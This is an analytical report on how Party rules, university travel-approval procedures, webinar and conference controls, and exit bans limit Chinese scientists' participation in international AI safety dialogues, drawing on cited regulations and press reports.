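# Political constraints on Chinese scientists speaking in international AI forums

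## Who speaks at which forums, and who can object?

Chinese researchers regularly take part in international discussion of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They give papers at conferences, advise on expert reports, meet Western colleagues privately and sign joint declarations. Whether they can take part, and how freely they can speak, depends partly on the university, laboratory or company that employs them, the Communist Party organisation inside it, the ministries above it, and the US officials who decide on visas and sanctions.

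These unofficial contacts carry extra weight because the two governments have talked so little. The last official US–China dialogue on AI took place in May 2024, and Tsinghua University's CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, counts more than two years without another. Think tanks, experts and companies kept talking in the meantime, according to a participant in some of those exchanges who described them in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

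### Where they speak

Academic conferences are the most open setting. Reviewers choose the papers, authors appear under their own names, and nobody asks them to speak for a country. For example, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was presented at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Athens in June 2025. It compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries to look for common ground. Such meetings can still become political, as in a dispute over US sanctions at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

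A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts from different countries on a matter that concerns their governments. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, calls the meeting "track 1.5" if some officials join. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements, are a prominent Track II series. Participants speak in a personal capacity, but Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect people from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections than their American counterparts, and think this may limit what they can say. Foreign-policy and military professionals, rather than scientists, have filled most of the seats at recent Track II talks on AI, according to China-US Focus, a commentary site.

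The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) brought scientists together to summarise evidence, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, last updated in July 2025, lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee. Three other participants had roles that no government filled. Tsinghua University professors Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an organisation that tracks AI safety in China, belonged to the writing group.

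At intergovernmental summits, states speak and scientists attend as advisers or guests. China signed the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England but did not join the intergovernmental statement at the Seoul summit the following year. Siddiqui and colleagues record that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI nonetheless joined the company pledges at Seoul.

### What they do there

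Attending leaves the smallest record, at most a name on a guest list. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to consider not publishing the list, since some people find it easier to come and talk if it is kept private. But attendance is also what an employer can most easily stop. Zhang (2022), in *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges*, a study for the LeidenAsiaCentre in the Netherlands, found that some universities required staff to apply fifteen days ahead even to join a foreign webinar.

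A speaker leaves more of a record, though a prepared talk allows time to choose words and have a superior read them. Finding words that work for both foreign and domestic audiences is difficult. Wang Wen of Renmin University, whom Zhang cites, describes a thin line between language that foreigners can relate to and the official narrative; remarks made abroad can bring trouble at home from officials, colleagues or social media users. Answering questions is riskier than giving the talk, because nobody can clear an answer in advance. Chen Wenling of the China Centre for International Economic Exchanges has asked for a "mistake-tolerance mechanism" to cover what academics say abroad. Her request suggests that scholars worry about being punished for a slip, though it does not prove that anyone has been. Unlike an open conference, a private dialogue offers some protection, if everyone keeps to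 the rule of not repeating who said what.

Co-writing puts a scientist's name on a permanent text and spreads the responsibility for it. The *International AI Safety Report* goes further, with a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any supporting government. The venue also matters. The World Internet Conference, China's most prominent forum on internet governance, commissioned a report on AI safety led jointly by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report proposed a framework centred on the United Nations.

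Signing a joint statement leaves a scientist most exposed to criticism. Each signatory is answerable for every sentence, usually including a recommendation, and a critic can quote the statement years later without the discussion that produced it.

### Who employs them

A professor at a public university works for an institution under Party leadership. The CPC Central Committee's *中国共产党普通高等学校基层组织工作条例* (2021), the Party's regulation on its organisations in state universities, requires the president to run the university under the leadership of its Party committee (Article 3). The Party organisation in each department must guard the "political gate" in hiring, courses, textbooks and academic activities (Article 11), and the staff Party branch carries out a political check on professional titles, promotion and appraisal (Article 12). "Academic activities" is broad enough to cover a conference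 abroad. A department that dislikes a scientist's foreign engagements can therefore use these checks as well as the travel form.

Central and provincial authorities finance the leading universities, and Zhang notes that looser rules on foreign exchange would give administrators less control over how the money is spent. Scientists may gain little from international ties, which Wang Wen says do not count in Chinese academics' career evaluations.

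Zeng Yi is a researcher at a state laboratory in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy's institutes, like public universities, are "public institutions" (shiye danwei), the Chinese category for state bodies that provide services such as research and teaching. China Daily's *CPC releases rules on managing public institution leadership* (2022) summarises the Party's separate rules for selecting and supervising the heads of such bodies. The state also funds some laboratories whose status is less obvious. Guest and colleagues describe the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models, as a quasi-government organisation funded by the central government and the city.

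The *事业单位工作人员处分规定* (2023), issued by the CPC Central Organization Department and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, sets penalties for staff of public institutions, including professors and state researchers, whether or not they are Party members. Under Article 16, anyone who harms the nation's honour or interests in dealings with foreigners receives a demerit, or in graver cases demotion or dismissal. The penalty for publishing an article, speech, declaration or statement against Party leadership or the socialist system is dismissal. A demerit lasts twelve months, during which the scientist cannot be considered for a higher professional title. The institution or the department above it decides the penalty. A text on AI risk is unlikely to attack Party leadership, but "honour or interests" is a much broader phrase, and the rules do not define it.

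Those staff rules don't cover researchers at private companies, whose employers pay their salaries and decide on promotions. The Party is present in these companies through branches, and since 2018 it has also required branches in commercial buildings and business districts, according to South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping targets grass roots in push to extend Communist Party control*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's long-term aims for AI still seriously constrain individual companies and scientists.

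Company researchers may also be losing the greater freedom to travel they once had. Since early 2026 the authorities have restricted foreign trips by leading AI specialists at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean summary, adds that China had previously aimed such controls at university researchers, nuclear scientists and the staff of state-owned firms.

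The Chinese state wants think-tank scholars to speak abroad but is wary of how foreigners may influence them there. A 2015 policy document that Zhang quotes gives think tanks a role in public diplomacy and in strengthening China's international voice. A year earlier, the Party's discipline inspectors had accused the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body that advises the government, of being ideologically infiltrated by foreign powers. CASS scholars still appear at prominent events. Zhao Hai, for example, used the World Economic Forum in Davos to call for a revival of official AI talks with Washington, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US Launch AI Dialogue*.

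Some careers span more than one of these groups. Wang Jian, one of two Chinese members of the UN's 40-person scientific panel on AI, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs ZJ Lab, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

The constraints depend on a scientist's discipline as well as their employer. Zhang finds that in the natural sciences, Chinese institutions worry mainly about leaks of classified technology and data, while in the social sciences they worry about opinions that depart from the official line. AI risk does not fit neatly into either category. A computer scientist who presents a testing method is doing ordinary science, but when the same person calls for limits on AI development, they are starting to talk about state policy, and institutions may well treat them with some of the caution they apply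 to social scientists. This is an inference from Zhang's study, which dates from 2022 and collects complaints only from scholars in the social sciences and humanities.

### Four kinds of limit

The State Council's Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, is the clearest current example of a legal prohibition. It allows exit bans, which prevent people from leaving China, on citizens whom the authorities consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

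More routinely, staff need foreign-affairs approval (waishi shenpi) from their institution or a higher authority before they take part in an activity with foreign partners. Border guards do not enforce an employer's refusal as they would an exit ban, but under the 2023 penalty rules, staff who leave the country in breach of regulations receive a demerit, or a demotion in serious cases.

Informal penalties, such as a stalled promotion, a withheld invitation or an online pile-on, are not set out in written rules. They work mostly through self-censorship, as people keep silent or soften their words to avoid a penalty that nobody has explicitly threatened. Self-censorship is very hard to measure because it leaves no record of what people chose not to say. The nearest thing to a count covers foreign scholarship. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, a survey of more than 500 people who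 study China, found that such experiences were "rare but real". About 9 per cent reported that the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for informal questioning, within a ten-year period. This figure is a poor guide to the experience of Chinese citizens whose careers depend on the state, because they have more to lose.

Foreign governments also impose limits. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that the United States had revoked or begun reviewing the visas of about thirty Chinese social scientists, institute heads and policy experts in a single year. A Chinese commentary on the report, published on the scholarly essay site Aisixiang, calls the policy regrettable. It concedes that some of these scholars report to the Chinese government when they return, but says that some American experts also report to their own government.

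### What counts as evidence

Published rules may show very little about practice. China's 1981 code of conduct for foreign affairs forbids personal relations with foreigners, but Zhang points out that most academic exchange with China over the past four decades could not have happened if officials had applied it literally. Practice can also be coordinated without a visible rule. Zhang found almost identically worded webinar regulations at universities in different parts of the country but no central order behind them, and concluded that the government had probably coordinated them. Scientists themselves may not know what rules apply to them. When China began vetting coronavirus research in 2020, some researchers had heard about it from their institutions and others had not, while the ministries seemed to have posted nothing, according to Nature's *China is tightening its grip on coronavirus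 research* (2020).

Press reports fill part of the gap, but they rely mostly on unnamed sources. These sources have good reason to stay anonymous. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *In China, sources face harassment, jail for speaking* (2017) cites a 2016 survey in which 26 per cent of foreign correspondents reported trouble for their sources. But readers cannot tell whether Bloomberg's informants had seen a written order or only heard of one, and the Ukrainian and Korean summaries of its story add no independent evidence.

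Scientists whose employers refuse them permission to speak at a forum seldom say so in public, presumably because they will need permission again. Researchers who seek them out meet the same reluctance to talk. *Researching China in Hard Times* describes informants who decline interviews because of a Western affiliation, and others who say less than they would have a decade ago.

Jia Qingguo, a former dean of international studies at Peking University, is an exception because he has complained under his own name. Jia (2021), in *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories*, wrote that departments had widened the range of contacts that need approval and raised the requirements for attending conferences. In a proposal to China's national political advisory body, he said that some institutes also wanted a detailed report after each meeting with a foreigner and allowed no more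 than two meetings a year with the same one. Jia did not name the institutes, and he works on international relations, not AI. Accounts of one requirement also differ, as South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’* has him describing "the approval of two persons", whereas the Chinese text that Zhang reproduces requires at least two people to attend the meeting together.

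Any claim about what Chinese scientists may say or sign should therefore state whether it rests on a published rule, a named witness or an anonymous report. A rule can establish what an institution may demand, but not how often it does. Witnesses are needed to establish what happens in practice, and a named witness like Jia can vouch only for the field and years he knows. Anonymous reports may be right, but they should be labelled as anonymous until a document or a named witness supports them.

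## How does a Chinese academic get permission to take part?

A Chinese professor who wants to speak at an AI safety meeting abroad needs foreign-affairs approval from the university, and sometimes from the authorities above it. Zhang explains that staff apply separately for each activity, usually to their institution's international office. If the university agrees, the trip counts as official travel (yin gong chuguo). The professor then travels on the university's behalf, normally on an official passport, and has to account for the trip afterwards.

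Many universities publish their procedures. One of the most detailed is the *南开大学因公出国（境）管理办法* (2024) of Nankai University, a public university in Tianjin. It applies to everyone at the university, from students to the president. Suppose a foreign institute has invited a Nankai computer science professor to speak at a meeting on AI safety, and the professor hopes to fly out on 1 December and return on 5 December.

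### From the invitation to the airport

The invitation letter must come from an institution in the country the professor will visit, on official paper. It has to give the professor's name and position, the purpose, dates and place of the visit, and who will pay (Article 21). A foreign university can easily write such a letter, but an organisation based in one country that holds its meeting in another may have more trouble if Nankai's staff read the clause literally. The professor may not accept invitations from overseas Chinese or from foreign missions in China, or use an intermediary to obtain an invitation.

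The trip should also appear in the department's travel plan. Academic trips enter the plan based on the professor's research projects and budget, and a late addition has to fit within the department's total for the year. This favours annual conferences over dialogues arranged at a few months' notice.

Next, the department posts the professor's name, schedule, flights, invitation letter and budget, along with a description of the host, on its website or noticeboard for at least five working days. In principle nobody may start approving the trip until this period is over, although the approval process for urgent trips can run at the same time (Articles 17 and 18). Public notice is a sensible check on junkets, but organisers of private dialogues may want to keep the guest list confidential. Nankai exempts matters that require secrecy, but it is doubtful that a foreign organiser's wish for discretion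 would qualify.

The department must also brief the professor and obtain signatures on the relevant papers, which it numbers and files (Article 19). Nankai's rules don't specify what the briefing must cover. Changzhou University's *常州大学教职工因公出国（境）管理办法* (2026) gives more detail and includes the pledge that travellers sign. They promise to keep to China's official external line on political, religious, ethnic or controversial questions when speaking in public or with journalists present. They also promise not to join marches, demonstrations or protest petitions with a political purpose, and to get the delegation leader's consent before meeting foreigners outside the programme. If anyone abroad questions them or tries to recruit them, they must report it to the university or the state security authorities.

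A professor could probably give a talk about testing methods without difficulty under this pledge, but an audience question about military AI or US export controls could cause problems, because the professor would have to know the official line and keep to it.

After the briefing, the professor applies online. Nankai requires applications at least 45 days before a trip abroad, so the deadline for a flight on 1 December is 17 October. The minimum is 30 days for Hong Kong or Macau and 60 for Taiwan. Staff who miss the deadline bear the consequences, and nobody can get approval retroactively (Article 22).

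The application goes to the relevant administrative offices, the professor's department and the Party committee responsible for that department. A university leader in charge of foreign affairs makes the final decision (Article 23). Before that, the department heads must check the traveller's identity, the purpose and necessity of the trip, the source of funding and any security risk. At Changzhou, the department's Party organisation also looks into the traveller's political record, family members and social relations.

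The approval an academic needs depends on rank. An application from a professor who heads a department goes up to the secretary of the university's Party committee. A doctoral student travelling to the same meeting doesn't need a signature from any Party committee and uses an ordinary passport. Senior scientists, whom organisers of high-level dialogues most want to invite, are therefore the most likely to need approval from the top of the university.

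Nankai lists several reasons for refusing a trip outright (Article 20). One is a mismatch between the traveller's field and the purpose of the trip, which could be a problem for an engineer invited to a governance meeting. Another is an earlier visa refusal by the same country on a private application, so a professor who was refused a US tourist visa may later be refused permission to attend a conference in the United States. The university also refuses anyone under investigation for breaches of discipline or law, and anyone legally barred from leaving China, a restriction separate from the employer's permission.

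Once the trip is approved, the professor applies for an official passport and visa through Tianjin's municipal foreign-affairs office. The university's international office keeps ordinary staff's official passports between trips, and travellers must return them within seven days of coming home. Each trip needs a new approval, even if the traveller has a valid multiple-entry visa. Researchers may ask to use an ordinary passport in special circumstances, but they must submit a separate written request and get further signatures before starting the main application.

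Academics who take leave and travel privately may still need permission. Nankai forbids staff to carry out official tasks on an ordinary passport without permission, and refuses to reimburse them if they do. Peking University's 2012 travel rules cover conferences abroad whether the state, the traveller or the host pays, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Comment on and Translation of Peking University’s Rules on Participation* (2020). Some universities also control holidays. Zhejiang Normal University's *浙江师范大学教职工因私出国（境）管理规定* (2026) requires staff to get approval before they go abroad to see family or as tourists, and places everyone with the rank of associate professor or above on a register.

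### What sends an application higher

Three clauses in Nankai's rules could make an AI safety meeting harder to approve than an ordinary computer science conference.

The university should refer the application to higher authorities, as circumstances require, if the meeting or visit touches on "important sensitive issues" or involves travel to sensitive countries or regions, or to current trouble spots (Article 19). The rules don't list these topics or places, so a university official has to decide whether a session on, for example, the loss of human control over AI is technical or political.

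The inviter's identity can matter as much as the topic. If the inviter has a "special or complex background", the university must apply stricter scrutiny or pass the case upwards (Article 21). Nankai does not define this phrase either. An established foreign university would seem safe, but an advocacy group, a new non-profit or a think tank with close ties to a foreign government would worry a cautious official more. Such organisations hold some of the dialogues on AI risk.

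Nankai also bans staff from foreign-funded training abroad if the organisers' background is complex and the topic sensitive. The ban doesn't cover conferences, but it could cover a foreign-funded summer school or fellowship in AI governance. Changzhou has the same ban. It also asks researchers attending a conference on research funds to explain the organiser's background and standing, and to present a paper or poster or otherwise contribute to the discussion. At East China Normal University in Shanghai, the international office reviews applications that rely on foreign money, under the university's *关于加强和改进教学科研人员因公临时出国管理办法* (2016).

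Officials have no list of what is sensitive, so their decisions depend largely on what they stand to lose. Nankai holds whoever sends a traveller responsible for that traveller, starting with the heads of the department. They will have to explain why they signed if the professor causes trouble abroad, but nobody will blame them if the professor misses a useful meeting. This probably makes them cautious even when no superior has asked them to be. Zhang cites a newspaper article from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that made a similar point about university administrators, some of whom regard bureaucracy as a necessary protection against risk.

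### Abroad and back again

Once abroad, the professor must follow the approved itinerary. Adding a city or country, or staying longer, requires new approval before departure, and Nankai warns against side trips within Europe's Schengen area. Changzhou gives the example of a teacher who has permission to spend five days in Germany from 5 January. The teacher would break the rules by leaving China on 4 January, arriving home on 11 January, or leaving the airport while changing planes in France.

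If a foreign colleague at an AI safety meeting suggests visiting a laboratory in the next city, or staying an extra day for a follow-up discussion, the Chinese professor cannot agree on the spot. Only events such as extreme weather or an accident excuse a longer stay, and the traveller has to document them.

A professor who returns on 5 December must hand in their passport by 12 December and complete the remaining steps by 4 January. Within those 30 days, the department must interview the professor and file a record of the conversation. The professor must also write a report, post it for at least five working days and submit it online, because the finance office will not settle the expenses without it (Articles 28 and 29).

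Nankai does not prescribe the interview questions. A busy department may treat the interview as a formality, or may ask who attended and what they said. Those questions are awkward after a private dialogue, where participants have agreed not to repeat who said what. The exemption for confidential material covers what law and regulations protect, so a promise to a foreign host may carry little weight.

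The penalties are mostly administrative. Nankai suspends the travel applications of staff who leave without permission, change the itinerary or misuse a passport, and it criticises their department in a circular. It may refuse to pay some or all of the costs, and serious cases can lead to disciplinary or legal proceedings (Article 31). For a scientist who relies on attending conferences regularly, a suspension may matter more than the unpaid costs.

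Nankai's rules do not require staff to submit the text of an ordinary talk for political approval, but they forbid travellers to reveal secrets or damage the country's image. Separate secrecy procedures apply to classified material.

Other universities follow the same sequence with different deadlines. South China Normal University's *教职工因公临时出国（境）申请及总结流程* (2024) sets the deadline at 60 days before a trip abroad, 15 days earlier than Nankai's, and requires applicants to account for every morning and afternoon of the visit. Beijing Forestry University's *关于加强和改进教学科研人员因公临时出国管理工作实施细则* (2016) requires staff to start at least two months ahead and to report within 20 days of returning. An invitation sent by foreign organisers eight weeks before a meeting may therefore be just in time for a Nankai professor with every document ready, but too late for one at the other two universities.

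### How the rules developed

Much of this paperwork came out of a campaign against corruption. In December 2012 Xi Jinping introduced the Eight-point Regulation, which told Party officials to cut back on meetings, foreign trips and travelling entourages. The Ministry of Education extended the campaign to universities with documents in 2013 and 2015. According to Zhang, the 2015 notice limited trips abroad to five days for one country, eight for two and ten for three, with at most six people in a group.

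South China University of Technology applied that notice in its *华南理工大学因公临时出国（境）管理办法（2016年修订）* (2016), which told staff to be selective about which invitations to conferences abroad they accepted.

Zhang argues that these limits were meant to stop people wasting public money, and that foreign observers are wrong to see them as a decision to discourage academic exchange. The details support him. The 2015 notice cited the Eight-point Regulation as its purpose, and it banned invitation letters from agencies and stopped travellers from bringing their spouses. Nankai still has similar rules and also requires official business to fill at least two-thirds of the time abroad.

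The 2013 document also told universities to strictly limit international conferences held by foreign non-governmental organisations, which looks more like political caution than thrift. Once a university has a system for checking whether a trip is worth the money, it can use the same forms and signatures to check whether the trip is politically safe.

In 2016 the Party and State Council acknowledged that travel limits designed for officials did not suit scientists, and circulated guidance allowing universities to treat academic trips by teachers and researchers differently from other official travel. Scientists who hold leadership posts can also be covered if the trip is academic. East China Normal University applied the guidance within months and set no limit on the number of academic trips, the size of groups or the length of stay. Nankai's current rules likewise leave these to "actual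 need", but still cap administrative visits at five, eight or ten days.

At these universities, the 2015 caps do not apply to a researcher on an academic trip, although Zhang presents them as limits on scholars and counts days abroad among the areas where rules have tightened. Some scholars elsewhere may not have been exempt. Chen Wenling, who works at a think tank, was still asking for more flexible travel rules in December 2020, and Zhang thinks she meant the five-day limit.

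The guidance also changed less than the British Council expected. Its *China relaxes controls on academic and research staff travelling overseas* reported that universities and research institutes would no longer need government approval before sending staff abroad. The British Council expected long waits at the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of Science and Technology to end. But under East China Normal University's new procedure of July 2016, applications still went to the city's foreign-affairs office after the university had signed them.

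Three years later, most universities directly under the Ministry of Education still could not approve their own staff's travel. Only 26 of the 75 had that power until late 2019, when the ministry gave it to the other 49 (Prest, 2019, *Chinese Ministry of Education delegates more autonomy to 49 universities*). The change removed a step for scientists at those universities, but it left the decision to administrators who, Zhang warns, may be no more lenient than the ministry. He could not test this because the pandemic stopped nearly all travel soon afterwards.

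The delegation did not help universities outside that group. At Changzhou, the Jiangsu provincial government still issues the final approval under the February 2026 rules. Those rules still treat researchers separately but forbid them to use administrative funds for academic trips. Departments normally cannot propose a trip that is not in the annual plan, though they may argue for an exception.

Documents from two universities are not enough to show that the new rules of 2026 tighten controls across the country, and Changzhou's documents mostly restate familiar controls. The national change of 2026, Order No. 841, concerns exit and entry at the border and does not replace the employer's procedure. Officials quoted in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) present it as a response to new risks in cross-border travel.

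University travel rules can become less explicit about politics over time. Nankai's rules of March 2016 listed support for the Party's line and policies among the conditions for travel. The 2024 version drops that condition for individual travellers, although its opening article commits the university to strengthening the Party's leadership of foreign contacts.

### Joining from a desk in China

Universities extended their travel procedure to online meetings, even though these require no passport or visa and avoid most of the cost. On 20 August 2020 Peking University told staff and students to apply at least 15 days before any online international conference with a foreign host, in a notice that Human Rights in China published with a translation. Applicants fill in the ordinary travel form, choose "attend online international conference" as the type of visit and enter the host's country as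 their destination. They attach an invitation or programme that shows the topics and agenda. Departments must check each application strictly, and meetings with hosts in Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan need the same approval.

The notice refers to unnamed documents "from the higher-ups" on managing online foreign affairs. Zhang found no central order behind the similar rules at several universities, but this phrase strengthens his suspicion that the government coordinated them.

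Tsinghua University has a separate form for online meetings, set out in *在线会议申请流程* ("Online meeting application process"). The applicant gives the host's name and country, the content of the meeting, the issues it involves and the reason for taking part. Two people in the department check an ordinary professor's application before it goes to the international office for two more reviews. Any reviewer can ask for more material or end the process. If the host is in Taiwan, the university must also send the application outside the university for approval.

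Human Rights in China objected that such rules discourage academic debate even if universities reject few applications. It asked whether a mainland legal scholar would dare to apply to join a seminar on Hong Kong's national security law. It also criticised the instruction to keep secrets, because Chinese law defines secrets so broadly that a cautious speaker may avoid subjects that are legal to discuss. These concerns are reasonable, though the organisation's examples were hypothetical and came within a week of the notice.

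Scholars in China reacted more calmly. Those interviewed for Times Higher Education's *Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars* (2020) saw no great change from existing practice, and one expected the university to apply the rules flexibly. A foreign academic at Peking University had learned of the rules only from the press. Times Higher Education had also heard that other Chinese universities already had similar rules.

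Both reactions may be right. An academic whose department readily approves technical webinars loses very little. But as Zhang points out, the fifteen-day deadline still causes trouble when registration opens late. It would also rule out a call that researchers might want to hold at short notice after a serious AI incident or the release of a new model, though Peking University's notice doesn't make clear whether such a call counts as an "online international conference".

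### Hosting the foreigners instead

If foreign scientists are invited to China, the Chinese participants don't have to travel abroad, but the hosts need separate approval for the conference. The 2019 reform did not change this requirement. Six universities, including Peking University, could approve their own international conferences from 2001 until the ministry took back that power in 2007.

At Tsinghua, *国际会议正式报批管理* covers conferences, forums and seminars in mainland China with participants from two or more countries. Departments need approval before they announce such an event, promise to hold it or bid for it. They must apply at least three months before the planned announcement, or four months if the conference is major or on a sensitive subject. Organisers who want to give foreign guests reasonable notice must therefore apply much earlier than three or four months before the event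 opens.

A conference can count as "major" because of its size. The threshold is 100 foreign guests or 400 participants in the humanities and social sciences, and 300 foreign guests or 800 participants in natural science and technology. Organisers must choose one of these two categories on the form, which is awkward for AI safety because meetings on technical evaluations and on international rules could involve many of the same people. Whatever its size, a conference also counts as major if it concerns China's core interests, major sensitive issues or important international questions, or if former foreign vice-ministers or more senior figures attend. A dialogue between scientists and retired officials could therefore be "major" with twenty participants.

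The application form has questions about foreign organisations that take part or provide funding, and about the names used for Taiwan in conference papers and programmes. Several university offices may have to sign, including the publicity department. If a foreign non-governmental organisation is involved, the hosts may also have to register its activity with the authorities.

Tsinghua's controls on hosting conferences deal more directly with what people say than Nankai's controls on travel. The organiser signs a secrecy pledge and agrees to vet papers and participants. If a conference has sensitive content, Chinese speakers must provide a certificate from their employer stating that their papers contain nothing secret or sensitive. During the event, the organiser must monitor what delegates say and report any leak or sensitive content to the university. A Chinese scientist may therefore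 speak under closer supervision at such a meeting in Beijing than at a conference in London.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the government-affiliated national body for scientists and engineers, has its own procedure for approving international conferences that the national scientific societies it supervises want to hold in China. CAST's *关于进一步规范在华举办国际会议申报工作的通知* (2023) is marked as not for publication on the internet, but a member society posted it. Societies apply at least one month ahead if CAST can approve the conference, and at least three months ahead if the decision belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council decides on large events and on conferences about core national interests, major sensitive issues or important international questions.

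CAST wants societies to host international meetings, propose topics and give China more influence over the global scientific agenda. It also holds them responsible for "ideological security" and makes each appoint one or two politically reliable staff to handle foreign-affairs applications. It advises organisers to choose academic-sounding conference names and avoid "summit", "global conference" and "international forum", so a title like "Global AI Safety Summit" would go against its guidance.

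### Jia Qingguo's case against the system

In his 2021 proposal, Jia Qingguo described practices that go further than the university rules on travel and conferences, such as a cap of two meetings a year with the same foreigner. A scientist under such a limit would struggle to build the trust that private dialogue depends on, because the rules would forbid a third conversation that year, when the two people may finally be ready to discuss a difficult subject.

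Jia argued from the interests of the state rather than defending academic freedom as a right. His April 2021 article opened with a remark by Xi Jinping that openness brings progress and seclusion leads to backwardness. Jia wrote that China needs a timely and objective understanding of other countries to make sensible foreign policy, and that its experts cannot provide one without regular contact abroad. Exchange also helps scholars explain Chinese policy to foreigners, which the leadership wants them to do.

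He also described how delays can limit participation even when no official refuses permission. According to the South China Morning Post's report on his proposal, slow approval gives experts less reason to organise international conferences, and some have missed meetings abroad because permission did not arrive in time.

Jia's article gives no example of a policy that failed because experts lacked foreign contacts. The trade war may be one. The newspaper reports the view that Donald Trump's protectionism surprised China's leaders, who had underestimated anti-China feeling in Washington before the trade war began. Scholars with more foreign contacts might have warned them, though the leaders might have ignored the warning. Jia's argument is more convincing as the general point that a government will depend more on official channels and published material if it makes it hard for its experts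 to talk to foreigners.

He accepted that exchanges with political or security risks need some control. He proposed that only the small number of experts with access to confidential information should need approval, and that institutes and think tanks should decide on their own international conferences. That would free most university AI researchers from the approval requirement, but it might not free those at the most advanced laboratories, whose work the state has more reason to protect and whom foreign safety researchers may most want to meet.

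It is unclear how far Jia's complaints apply to AI scientists. Zhang treats Jia's examples as anecdotes, probably from international relations and neighbouring fields, and cites an earlier Leiden study which found that natural scientists in China were much less likely to experience political interference in their work. But under the written rules at Nankai, Peking University and Tsinghua, computer scientists follow the same travel and webinar procedures as academics in other disciplines. For a machine-learning researcher, this probably means little more than submitting forms by a deadline, unless the programme includes a session that an administrator considers political.

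Jia's proposal on conferences had little visible effect on CAST. In January 2023, CAST still required societies without a parent institution to get its approval, and the State Council's approval for anything large or sensitive.

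## Who can be barred from leaving China?

A scientist whose university has approved a trip can still be stopped at the border, because officers turn back anyone whom a competent authority has banned from leaving China. Employer approval and exit bans have different legal bases and procedures, according to a commentary on Order No. 841 by Huiyi Song and Chenxi Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. Press reports describe a third control, under which leading AI specialists must ask a government agency before they travel.

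### Refusal, approval and ban

For most academics, the most likely obstacle is their employer refusing permission to travel. The university or institute decides under its own travel rules and can refuse for a reason as minor as a missed deadline. Song and Guan regard travelling without this permission, or failing to return a passport that the employer keeps, as generally an internal administrative matter. Contesting a refusal would presumably mean complaining to the employer or the department above it. An employer that holds the scientist's passport can enforce its refusal without help from border officers.

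When someone must seek government approval to travel, the government makes the final decision instead of the employer. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say that agencies impose this requirement on people whose work in advanced AI they consider strategically important. The agencies do not seem to have published a rule, so an engineer who is told to seek approval cannot look up the criteria, the time limit for an answer or how to appeal. It is also unclear whether border officers would stop someone who tried to fly without seeking approval.

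An exit ban has a firmer legal basis. Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) lists the people who may not leave, including criminal suspects, parties to unresolved civil cases whom a court has barred from leaving, and anyone who a State Council department believes may endanger national security or interests. Order No. 841 adds other grounds. The authority that imposes the ban notifies the immigration administration, whose officers enforce it at the border. The person should normally receive written reasons and an explanation of how to challenge the decision.

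### Four reports, from advice to family approval

Since February 2025, the foreign press has reported four sets of restrictions on people in Chinese AI. All four reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government does not appear to have publicly confirmed any of them.

The Wall Street Journal published the earliest report on 28 February 2025. According to Timsina's (2025) Reuters summary, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. They also discouraged executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting US allies unless absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met. China's State Council Information Office did not immediately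 respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The newspaper's sources gave two reasons. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress in AI. They also feared that the United States might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request during Donald Trump's first term. The possibility of detention also gives travellers their own reason to stay at home, so some may have followed the advice willingly.

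This was advice that came with reporting duties, and no source described officers stopping anyone at the border. Its effect on international forums is hard to judge. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but Timsina gives no reason. There is better evidence of official influence in the case of another major AI start-up's founder, whom the newspaper did not name. That founder cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing.

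In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. Manus is a Singapore-based AI company with Chinese roots that the American company Meta bought for $2 billion in 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned both men to Beijing and questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules. After the meeting, officials told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes the account to three people with knowledge of the matter. The two men could still travel inside China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

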